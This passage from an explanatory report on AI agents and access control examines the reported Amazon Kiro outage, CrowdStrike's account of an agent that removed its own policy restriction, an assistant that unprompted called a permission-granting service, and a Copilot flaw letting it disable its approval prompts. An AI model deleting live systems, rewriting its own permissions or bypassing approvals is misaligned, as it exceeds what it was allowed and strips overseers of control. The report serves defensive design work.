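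In the third row, purge-job works as designed. It checks whether the delay has passed, finds that the delay is zero and destroys the volume. A separate identity for the second stage therefore does not protect the volume if the agent controls the condition on which that identity acts. The same applies if the agent can backdate the mark or read purge-job's credential.

Overreach alone can lead an agent to use these rights. A volume marked for deletion still takes up space, so an agent asked to free 200 gigabytes could complete the task by purging the volume or shortening the delay. The service should therefore set the purge time when the volume is marked, refuse to move it earlier, and let only administrators whose roles the agent cannot edit set the minimum delay. The delay should also cover backups, as it does at Railway.

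Somebody must also have permission to restore the volume. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action restorable: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By this standard, the web shop's deletion is only "hard to recover", because an engineer has to cancel the mark. Letting cleanup-agent cancel its own marks would remove the need for an engineer at little risk.

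### Holding back messages as well as files

Cordon, a research system, extends staging beyond files. It treats a whole task like a database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In an example from *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy and puts the message in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it traces which earlier results went into the message and checks the whole chain against a policy.

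Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45, adapters that imitated existing kinds of defence stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed both the workflows and the rules that defined a violation, so the result shows only that Cordon enforces its rules on cases the researchers anticipated. When a user approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

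The rollback test is closer to what YoloFS does. The researchers replayed five failed agent sessions, undid the damage and checked whether work could continue. Work could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon, in none with git's ordinary restore and reset commands, and in 12 with a reset that also removed untracked files. This supports the YoloFS developers' view that git is a poor safety net for agents. But YoloFS's 8 out of 11 can't be compared with Cordon's 45 out of 45, because the first counts how often an agent noticed damage by itself and the second counts how often fixed rules blocked an action.

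Another approach builds the undo into each tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, each tool saves whatever a reversal would need before it acts, and has a script that reverses the action. A tool that drops a database must first save its structure and rows, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards. Tools that send external mail or make payments are exceptions. They have no reverse script, so CoAgent holds their calls until every agent ahead in its ordering has committed. This prevents an agent from paying an invoice based on work that another agent then undoes.

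### What cannot be undone

An outbox can delay a message, but once the message is sent, the sender can only send a correction. A company can refund a payment, though the recipient may already have spent the money. Deleting published data doesn't remove it from the computers of people who downloaded it, and moving a robot back doesn't undo the injury to somebody it knocked over. Many other actions are only partly reversible. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command line run by a language model, notes that some services allow an undo only within a time limit, and that some cloud actions can be reversed without refunding the charge for them.

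Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone. They labelled 203 as having some effect, and 115 of those as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, he agreed with the draft label for 75 and chose a more severe class for 67, so the irreversible share may be higher.

Undo also becomes ambiguous when other people keep working. Suppose an agent damages one paragraph of a shared document at 10:00, a colleague corrects a different paragraph at 10:05, and someone restores the 9:59 version at 10:10. The restore removes both the agent's error and the colleague's correction. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with small test files, and restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. When the two changes were in separate paragraphs, a merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit.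 When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

They found the same problem in git, where a common way to undo a commit is to move the branch back one commit. If a colleague has added a commit since the agent's, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's. YoloFS gives agents working at the same time separate views of the files, but leaves other software to resolve conflicts between their changes.

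## An agent with an engineer's permissions: Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells to customers and uses on its own systems. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one region while an engineer was working with Kiro. Kiro apparently had the permissions of the engineer who ran it, so unlike the agent at PocketOS, it didn't need to find a powerful token that nobody had given it.

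The outage became public two months later, when the Financial Times reported it late on 19 February 2026. Amazon replied the next day with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*.

### Two accounts of the outage

The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. According to them, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set of resources the service ran on). The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon responded that "misconfigured access controls", not AI, caused the outage, and that no customer had inquired about it.

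| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | AWS cost management features | One service, Cost Explorer, in one region |
| For how long? | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Who chose the deletion? | Kiro | No answer |
| What allowed it? | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
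| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding tool | None that affected AWS |

Both sides accept that the outage happened in December, that it affected a cost-tracking service, that an AI tool was in use and that the engineer had broad permissions. Amazon called the tool's presence a coincidence. It also described the affected region both as one of 39 worldwide and as one of two in mainland China. The second description better conveys what customers there experienced. The lack of inquiries is weak evidence that the outage was short, because many customers could go half a day without checking a cost report.

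Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second reported outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company accepts that there was a second event and denies only that it belonged to AWS. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* still repeats the claim of at least two AWS incidents.

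Neither account establishes what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion, or whether anything in its input marked the environment as live. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's post neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Engineers who keep a template for an environment often repair it by deleting and recreating it. In staging this may be the quickest fix, so the choice alone doesn't show that the model malfunctioned. If the engineer read and accepted the plan, a person made the final decision on bad advice, but if nobody saw it, the agent made a mistake or overreached. Amazon's internal review of the outage, which the Financial Times mentions, might answer these questions.

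Amazon also said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. But Kiro's *Privacy and security*, in a copy from April 2026, describes a default mode, Autopilot, that lets the agent take several steps autonomously, although commands that Kiro doesn't recognise still need approval. That copy dates from four months after the outage, and AWS engineers may have used other settings. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both outages engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was reviewing each command. Kiro also has a setting that approves every tool automatically, which Amazon advises users never to turn on in production.

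### How an agent inherits permissions

A program, including an agent, normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it. In a typical AWS setup, an engineer who wants to work on a live service first assumes a role, and AWS issues temporary credentials for the session. The engineer's command-line tools sign every request with these credentials. An agent running in the same terminal uses the same tools and therefore the same credentials. AWS receives a correctly signed request from the engineer's session and has no reason to treat it differently. AWS says that the server that connects outside agents to its cloud also "uses your credentials" and so needs the permissions that the user would need for a direct call.

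According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two accounts are consistent, because an agent that gets its operator's permissions also gets any that the operator should not have had.

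An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions gets far more access than its task requires. An engineer's role usually covers everything the job might call for, including emergency repairs, and companies accept this because they trust the engineer to use most of that access rarely. The agent gets the same access but lacks the engineer's knowledge of which systems are fragile or which colleague to ask first. Inherited permissions also weaken accountability. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn that an agent with a local user's account can impersonate that user, so the organisation can no longer prove who carried out an action.

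### The intersection rule

AWS offers ways to give an agent only part of a role. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains how the service combines several policies when it evaluates a request. (IAM, for identity and access management, is the AWS permission system.) Three policies matter most here, and each describes a set of operations:

- *R*, the operations that the role's own policies allow
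- *B*, the permissions boundary, a ceiling that an administrator sets for the role
- *S*, the session policy, a further limit that applies only to one temporary session

If *D* is the set of operations that any of these policies explicitly denies, the session's effective rights are

effective rights = (*R* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) − *D*

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", so an operation must appear in all three to be allowed, and a single explicit denial removes it. The boundary and the session policy grant no permissions by themselves. In one AWS example, a user's boundary covers storage, monitoring and servers, but her own policy allows only the creation of new users. The two sets don't overlap, so she can do nothing. If an administrator sets no boundary or no session policy, that set drops out of the formula. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* adds policies for a whole organisation, which narrow the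 intersection further.

The following table applies the rule to an invented cost-reporting service. The engineer and the agent have separate sessions of the same role. Only the agent's session has a session policy, which does not allow deletion. An administrator has denied all changes to settings while the monthly bills are being calculated.

| Operation | Role | Boundary | Agent's session policy | Explicitly denied | Engineer | Agent |
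|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restart servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the environment | Yes | Yes | No | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Edit roles | Yes | No | No | No | Refused | Refused |

If the agent decides to delete and recreate the environment, AWS refuses the deletion request because the session policy doesn't allow it, even though the role and the boundary do. The agent receives an error and can report its plan to the engineer, who can still carry out the deletion. However, the agent could interrupt the service by restarting every server at once, because the session policy only limits which operations it can perform, whatever their consequences.

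This protection has gaps. The session policy helps only if the agent cannot reach the engineer's credentials, and on a shared laptop it often can. A boundary works only if the identity it restricts cannot edit it, which was the weakness in the case CrowdStrike reported in March 2026. AWS also documents an exception to the formula, in which a policy attached to a resource, such as a stored secret, grants access directly to a role session in the same account. The boundary and session policy do not limit that grant unless they explicitly deny the operation, so explicitly denying operations that an agent must never perform is safer than leaving them off an allow list.

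AWS can also deny an action to agents alone. The AWS Security Blog describes a marker, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, that is true when a request arrives through one of AWS's own managed servers for agents. A policy can deny deletion whenever the marker is true without affecting the engineer's direct requests. The blog explains that companies running their own agent servers have to add a comparable label themselves. If an agent runs commands in the engineer's terminal, its requests look like the engineer's, so a denial that depends on the marker would not apply.

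### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It is right about access control. The service checks the role, so a role that allows deletion allows it whether the request comes from a script, a web console or an engineer. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion in every case. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers probably shouldn't have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not".

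The argument establishes that any tool could have deleted the environment, but not how likely each tool is to do so. Suppose the engineer's role allows 300 kinds of operation and a release script uses 12 of them (both numbers are invented). The script can go wrong only with those 12, which its author chose in advance and colleagues may have reviewed. An agent can request any of the 300, and it chooses among them while it works. An excessive permission that no script used was harmless, but it becomes a risk once somebody runs an agent with the same role.

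Engineers also sometimes choose the wrong operation, but an engineer typing commands usually works slowly enough to notice a warning or be interrupted by a colleague. An agent can send requests as fast as a script but, unlike a script, can also improvise, as the agent at PocketOS did. Speed matters less when a person must approve a call before it runs, so this objection to Amazon's argument is mainly a reason to add an approval step.

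In its own security guidance, AWS treats agents differently from other developer tools. AWS News' *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) summarises this guidance, which the company published four months after the outage. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use every permission it has, at machine speed and without human judgement. Customers should therefore set permissions by how much damage they could accept, not only by what the agent is supposed to do.

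Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require error rates for comparable production changes made with and without agents, and Amazon gave none. On the known facts, "user error" and "AI error" may both be partly right, because the role's permissions allowed the deletion and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to carry it out. Restricting the role's permissions is the more dependable remedy because it doesn't depend on which action the agent chooses.

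### Second-person approval

After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". This is a form of second-person approval, in which someone other than the requester must accept a change before it takes effect. The idea is old, and Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege, comparing it to a lock with two keys that no single accident or deception can open.

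Under this rule, when an agent proposed to delete an environment, the runtime could hold the call while a second engineer reviewed the operation, the environment's name and a note that it is live. If the engineer approved, the enforcement point would accept only that exact call, so the agent could not change the target afterwards. The agent must not have access to the second engineer's account. Kiro's ordinary approval prompt offers weaker protection because it goes to the person who started the task and wants it finished.

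The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the review covers access by agents. The phrase "production access" is also ambiguous. If a colleague approves four hours of access for an engineer, the engineer's agent could delete an environment in the second hour without the colleague ever seeing the command. The colleague would have a direct chance to stop the deletion the Financial Times described only if they had to approve each destructive operation.

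Even then, the colleague has to read the request. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which agents ask so often that people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this to a known attack on login systems, in which an intruder sends repeated confirmation prompts until the victim accepts one. People can also skip checks that they believe are necessary. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. It found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey asked about code, not production commands, so it supports the concern about fatigue only indirectly.

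A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests would do harm. A careful reviewer who approves the 990 harmless requests and catches 9 of the harmful ones has an approval rate of 99.1%, close to the 100% of a reviewer who clicks "allow" every time. To tell the two apart, a company could occasionally insert a test request that ought to be refused but would do no harm if approved, and count how many reviewers refuse it.

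The better remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Rules can block forbidden operations and allow harmless ones, so that people review only the rest. According to Kiro's documentation, the software first blocks denied commands, then applies a limit that the agent cannot loosen, and asks for approval only if the request passes both checks. A user therefore cannot approve a forbidden deletion by habit. AWS Greenlight also puts the authorisation check outside the model.

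### A triage agent that mostly reads

In August 2026, a developer on the Kiro team described a much more limited use of the same product in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). His team uses Kiro's command-line version to investigate alarms from the systems that serve Kiro's users. When an alarm creates a ticket, a dispatcher starts a separate agent session. The agent searches logs and measurements, tests possible causes and posts its evidence to the ticket. In his example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and a diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

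Of this agent's tool calls, 96.9% are reads. Somarouthu describes the reads as safe and reversible, and says that "the rest can be gated", meaning that they can be made to pass some check before they run. At that rate, about 31 of every 1,000 tool calls would not be reads, which is few enough for a person to examine properly.

The agent reaches AWS accounts through read-only connections, so it isn't allowed to restart, change or delete anything in them. Engineers decide what happens next. In the Sunday example, the agent recommended an action, and the on-call engineer chose between escalating the problem and fixing a bug. The agent may also draft new playbooks, the written procedures that guide its later investigations, but engineers review them. If an agent with these limits had concluded in December that the best fix was to delete and recreate the environment, it could only have recommended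 that on a ticket.

The read-only connections are much better evidence that production is safe than the 96.9% figure. That figure counts every call equally, but a single deletion among thousands of reads can cause an outage. It is also partly a result of the restriction, since an agent without write access to AWS accounts will mostly make read calls. Even reads can be unsafe, because logs can contain customer data or keys.

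Somarouthu also reports a failure in how the agent learns. The system stores engineers' corrections as lessons and adds them to every future session, but the process that captures them once accepted whatever text was pending. A bad lesson could mislead many later investigations. If the agent has read-only access, the likely damage is a series of wrong diagnoses, which an engineer can still reject. An agent with an engineer's full role could repeatedly make changes in production because of the same lesson.

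Someone still has to make the repair after the diagnosis, however. An engineer who hands that step to another agent with full permissions recreates the conditions of the Kiro incident in December 2025.

### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so organisations are already using them for more than it advises.

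The agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. A trusted registry should list each agent and its permitted roles, and systems should refuse any agent that is missing from it. An agent that runs under an engineer's credentials does not meet these requirements. The agencies name "unintended role inheritance" as one way agents acquire more access than they need.

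The agencies ask for agents to have the fewest possible rights, short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and a fresh authorisation check for every request. They also say that agents must not modify their own privileges, and that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Their examples of such actions are system resets and the deletion of critical records.

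In one of their invented scenarios, a person inherits an agent's permissions. A company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Applying the intersection rule to the requester as well would prevent this, since the agent could then do only what both it and the insider had permission to do.

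The agencies ask organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly, define legal accountability in their policies, and stop agents from writing to the logs that record their actions. Their guidance is not binding, and it lists well over a hundred recommended practices without ranking them, so a small company has to work out where to begin. For a company in Amazon's position, giving the agent its own identity would be a sensible first step, because narrower permissions and clearer logs both depend on it.

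NIST is working on the identity problem in more detail but has not yet produced a standard for it. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November 2026 conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Fisher and Galluzzo argue in their NIST post that much of the necessary technology, such as OAuth 2.0, already exists. They expect consumer services to be harder than companies' internal systems, because a business has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people.

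The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper uses "AI". A copy of the page from November 2026 still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It is still using that feedback to decide whether to build a working demonstration or publish something else.

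## An agent changes the policy that restricts it: the case reported by CrowdStrike, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, George Kurtz described an agent that had modified its own privileges. About five weeks later, the six agencies told organisations never to let agents do this. Kurtz is the founder and chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting attacks on companies' computers. He told the story in a 20-minute keynote at the RSAC 2026 Conference, an annual meeting of the security industry in San Francisco. According to the programme entry, RSA Conference's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), the talk would cover "three critical failures happening now" and a framework for deploying AI at full speed.

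### Kurtz's account

VentureBeat (2026) reports that the agent belonged to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company, one of the 50 largest in the United States by revenue. The agent was trying to fix a problem but lacked the necessary permission, so it removed the restriction. No attacker had taken it over. It passed every identity check, and the company discovered the change by accident.

If this is right, the agent was not allowed to make the repair but was allowed to edit the policy that forbade it. This could easily happen with a chief executive's account, which may have accumulated administrative rights that its owner never uses. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that an agent should never have more privileges than the person it acts for. That rule would not have prevented the change if the chief executive could also edit the policy.

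SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), written by a journalist who attended the conference, gives a different account, in which a company "fed an agent its security policy" and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. It mentions neither a chief executive nor a missing permission. The difference matters because "security policy" can mean a document for employees or the rules that an enforcement point applies, and editing a document changes nobody's rights unless some system reads its rules from it. The two outlets also differ on a second incident from the keynote. VentureBeat describes 100 agents on Slack, a workplace chat service, where one agent found a defect and another committed the fix without human approval. SiliconANGLE describes a single agent that joined a Slack channel and got around every security boundary.

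Kurtz did not name the company, and neither he nor the company seems to have published a technical report. It is not publicly known which policy the agent changed, how long the change lasted or whether it did any damage. Kurtz also had a commercial interest in the story. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the day before the keynote that CrowdStrike was launching products to monitor and control agents, and in September CrowdStrike (2026) introduced another, Falcon Guardian. The story is unconfirmed, but none of this makes it false, and large companies often insist on anonymity.

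VentureBeat adds that every identity product launched at the conference "missed" the two incidents. This criticism is unfair because the incidents happened before the launches.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, developer Vivek Vuppala describes a smaller case that he saw himself while testing a company assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request it was supposed to file and called the service that grants permissions. Nobody had told it to do this or planted an instruction. Vuppala's assistant tried to grant access to a person, while Kurtz's agent removed a restriction on itself, but both overreached by targeting the access rules. Whether such a call succeeds depends on the credential used to make it.

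### Why the right to edit the policy includes the rest

Most rights allow a fixed set of operations, such as reading a database. Policy write access lets its holder add rules granting any other right the policy can grant. A security review should therefore treat an agent that can edit the policy as if it already had all those rights.

An agent that can change its own policy can also remove a permission after using it. At 10:00 it could grant itself permission to delete a database, then delete the database at 10:01 and restore the old policy at 10:02. A quarterly review of the policy would find nothing unusual. Only a log of changes, stored where the agent cannot edit it, would show what happened.

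An access matrix makes it possible to calculate what an agent could eventually do. The matrix is a table with a row for each identity, a column for each object, and the identity's current rights in each cell. The example below has one agent, a database and a policy object. The possible rights are read, write and delete on the database, and assign and edit on the policy. Two rules let the agent gain rights:

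1. An identity with "assign" may give itself any role that the policy already defines. The only role here is "maintainer", which includes write on the database and edit on the policy.
2. An identity with "edit" may give itself any right on either object.

The agent starts with the read right on the database and the assign right on the policy. Its reachable rights are these two plus every right added by applying both rules repeatedly to the growing set, until a round adds nothing.

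| Round | Database | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | read | assign |
| 1 | read, write | assign, edit |
| 2 | read, write, delete | assign, edit |
| 3 | nothing new | nothing new |

In round 1, the agent takes the maintainer role. In round 2, it uses the edit right from that role to give itself the delete right. An administrator who looked only at the starting row would see that the agent can read a database and assign roles, but would miss that it can gain all five rights in two rounds.

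In symbols, if *R*ₙ is the set of rights after round *n* and *G*(*R*) is everything the rules allow a holder of *R* to add, then

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ *G*(*R*ₙ)

and the calculation stops when *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ. It must stop, because every round except the last adds at least one of a limited number of rights. The order in which the agent uses the rules doesn't matter, since neither rule takes a right away.

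If an administrator removes "assign" from the starting row, neither rule applies and the agent can only ever read the database. If the administrator leaves "assign" but adds a denial of "edit" that the agent cannot change, the agent can still take the maintainer role and gain "write", which leaves it with three of the five rights. If the denial covers only "delete", the agent ends up with four.

### A question with no general answer

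Real systems have many more rules, some of which create new identities and objects. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether a computer could always determine if an identity might someday obtain a given right. They modelled a protection system as an access matrix with a list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then makes one or more changes. It can add or remove a right, create or destroy an identity, and create or destroy an object. A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can add that right to a cell where it was absent.

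They proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every system. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. The rights in the cells represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and each command carries out one step of the computation. Creating new identities extends the tape as far as necessary. They arranged the commands so that a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always predict whether the right appears could therefore predict whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

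The question does have an answer when the commands are limited:

| Limit on the commands | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but possibly very slowly (NP-complete) |
| No command creates an identity or object | Yes, but possibly very slowly (PSPACE-complete) |
| No command creates or removes anything; commands only add rights | Yes, quickly for a fixed set of commands, by the method above |
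| Commands may create but never remove anything | No |

Harrison and Ruzzo proved the last result in 1978. A year earlier, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder had shown that under one useful family of rules, the take-grant model, the question can be answered in time proportional to the size of the system, even though identities can create new objects. The one-change limit is too strict for most real systems, because creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes.

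Despite the general result, some systems can be checked and shown to be safe. A company can take a snapshot of its identities and resources, leave out the commands that create new ones, and run the calculation above. With 50 identities, 1,000 resources and 10 kinds of right, there are 500,000 possible entries, which a computer can handle easily. But the answer applies only to that snapshot, so it may not hold once an agent creates a role or starts another agent with its own identity. Blocking those operations limits the tasks the agent can do but makes it much easier to calculate which rights it could obtain.

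Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also suggested leaving trusted people out of the matrix. An owner can always give a file away, so including the owner would make almost every system look unsafe. Companies similarly trust administrators not to rewrite permissions for convenience, although administrators have always been able to do so. VentureBeat writes that access systems built for people assume the holder of an identity will not rewrite permissions. An agent that may use any available route to finish a task has not earned the trust given to administrators, so it should stay in the matrix.

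### Indirect policy write access

An agent can gain rights without opening the policy itself, by changing something from which another system works out what the agent may do.

| What the agent can change | Effect on its rights |
|---|---|
| Role assignments | The roles stay the same, but the agent now has a stronger one |
| Group membership | The policy gives rights to a group, and the agent joins it |
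| Deployment configuration | A deployment service applies the agent's change using its own, wider rights |
| The agent's own settings file | The runtime reads from this file which calls need approval |

Deployment configuration is easy to overlook because the agent never sends a request to the policy service. Many companies keep their cloud settings, including roles, in files alongside their code. When a file changes, a deployment service applies the change to the live system, so it needs write access to the policy. If it applies changes without review, an agent that can edit the file effectively has the same access. The access matrix can represent this with a third rule, under which anyone who can change a service's instructions gains the service's rights. An agent that starts with only the rights to read the database and edit the deployment file then gains the right to edit the policy in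 round 1 and everything else in round 2.

Group membership is often harder to trace because the list may be in a staff directory that another department runs. The people who maintain the cloud policy may not know who can add members.

A settings file controls the runtime's checks but has no effect on the cloud service. If an agent turns off its own approval prompts, the service still refuses any operation that the agent's credential doesn't cover. On a developer's machine, however, the prompts may be the only check between the agent and every command the developer could run. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let the coding assistant change its own approval setting. Microsoft warned in its advisory that the flaw allowed an attacker to run code on the user's machine. The rules file that YoloFS keeps for later sessions carries a similar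 risk.

Restoring an old copy of an agent can also restore rights that an administrator has since removed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools and save their state between tasks. When the runtime starts a new process from a saved state, it allows only the rights that appear in both the saved copy and the source's current rights, so rights withdrawn after the save do not return. Agents can also add tools without gaining authority over existing resources. For example, if an agent wrote itself a "delete database" tool, the runtime would still refuse the deletion.

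In Zhang's tests, the runtime recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119. Zhang wrote both the system and the tests, and acknowledges that the runtime isolates programs less strongly than an operating system's kernel can.

VentureBeat advises companies to list every agent that can write to security policies, identity settings, firewall rules or access lists, and to mark those that can change their own controls. This is a sensible start, but a company that checks only those four could miss a deployment file or an agent's settings. Calculating which rights each agent can reach is more thorough if the company has recorded the indirect routes as rules.

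### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

The simplest safeguard is to let only a separate administrative account edit the policy. An engineer would use one account for daily work and another, preferably on a different machine, for changing access roles. An agent started from the daily account would then lack permission to edit the policy. If VentureBeat's report is accurate, this would probably have stopped the chief executive's agent. The safeguard fails if somebody leaves an administrative token in a file the agent can read, as happened at PocketOS, or starts an agent from the administrative account to save time. It also does not prevent an agent from changing the policy indirectly through an ordinary account.

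A company can add an explicit denial that overrides every grant, as AWS allows. The denial should cover changing policies, assigning roles, creating identities and editing the denial itself, and administrators should store it at a level the agent's account cannot change. It still works if somebody later gives the agent too broad a role by mistake. But administrators have to list the operations to deny, and a cloud provider may later add a way to change permissions that isn't on the list. A denial in the cloud account also cannot control a staff directory run by another company.

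Neither safeguard depends on anyone noticing a bad change in time, so they are better first choices than approvals or alerts. They can cause problems in an emergency, when the only engineer awake may not have access to the administrative account. Companies often keep an emergency account for such cases, and they need to keep its key away from agents too.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

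Some policy changes are necessary, and a second person can review each one before the enforcement point uses it. The reviewer usually sees the lines added or removed, which can hide the effect of the change. Suppose an agent proposes one new line that adds the agent to the group "database-maintainers", which can delete 14 databases. The reviewer should see those 14 deletion rights as well as the new line.

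Reviewers should also see the agent's reachable rights, because an agent or an attacker can split a change into parts that look harmless. One proposal might let the reporting group assign roles, and another, two weeks later, might add the agent to that group. Together they give the agent the starting row of the access matrix above, from which it can reach every right. A reviewer who sees only the lines in the second proposal is unlikely to catch this, but a program that recalculates the agent's reachable rights after each proposal would flag it. Software can also compare the old and new policies, as the section on Cedar and AWS Greenlight explains.

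The approval must require something the agent cannot produce. Vuppala points out in Biometric Update that a record of approval is meaningless if the agent can click its own approve button, and recommends a passkey (a login key stored on a person's device) or a biometric check for riskier requests. The security company Hypr follows this approach in a product described in Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. The product routes an agent's connections through a gateway that keeps the credentials, and asks a human supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. This proves that a person approved, though not necessarily a second person. Hypr can block traffic from coding agents on Macs, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what they do.

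In Zhang's runtime, approval is an additional condition and never grants rights. If an agent lacks a right, a tired reviewer who clicks "allow" cannot grant it by accident. When the agent needs that right, someone with the proper authority must grant it separately.

A digital signature can keep changes made to the policy after the review from taking effect. An administrator signs the approved version with a private key, and the enforcement point rejects any version whose signature doesn't match, including one edited by an agent. A later section describes signed permissions for robots.

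Signatures also have weaknesses. An old policy still has a valid signature, so an agent could restore an earlier, more permissive version unless the enforcement point also checks the version number. Many companies let a deployment service sign automatically, and an agent that can instruct that service can get its own changes signed. The policy's signature also doesn't cover the group list that the policy refers to. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the text, but the text may still contain a mistake.

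### Noticing a change afterwards

The company in Kurtz's account found the change by accident, so it probably had no working alert for policy edits. Zaitsev argues that security software should watch what agents do instead of trying to judge their intentions, because language makes deception easy while actions leave a structured record. His argument is good for policy changes, because a log can show whether a policy file changed and which program changed it, even when the agent's intentions are hard to establish.

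VentureBeat compared products from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks in March and found that none had a dedicated feature for detecting an agent that rewrites its own policy. CrowdStrike's software could record the file change but had no specific rule for it. Cisco's gateway looked for unusual patterns of tool calls but did not monitor policy files on the user's computer. Microsoft's software could tighten access during an attack, and Palo Alto Networks tested agents for this behaviour only before deployment. The comparison may be out of date, since CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian in September.

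A company can monitor policy changes without waiting for a dedicated product, because cloud services generally log these changes and let customers attach alerts to the log. The difficulty is choosing which changes should trigger an alert. If a company made, say, 200 policy changes a week and each one triggered an alert, staff would soon ignore the alerts. Alerting only when an identity increases its own rights would produce far fewer alerts, and it would have caught a change like the one VentureBeat describes. But it would miss a change that the agent made through a deployment service, because the log would name the service rather than the agent. To catch those cases, the company has to record who gave the service its instructions.

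An alert also arrives after the change, so the agent can use its new rights before an engineer reads it. The service could delay changes that increase an agent's rights, as Railway did for deletions, so that the engineer can read the alert before the rights take effect. Urgent repairs would then have to wait or go through an administrator.

### Credentials bound to a measured configuration

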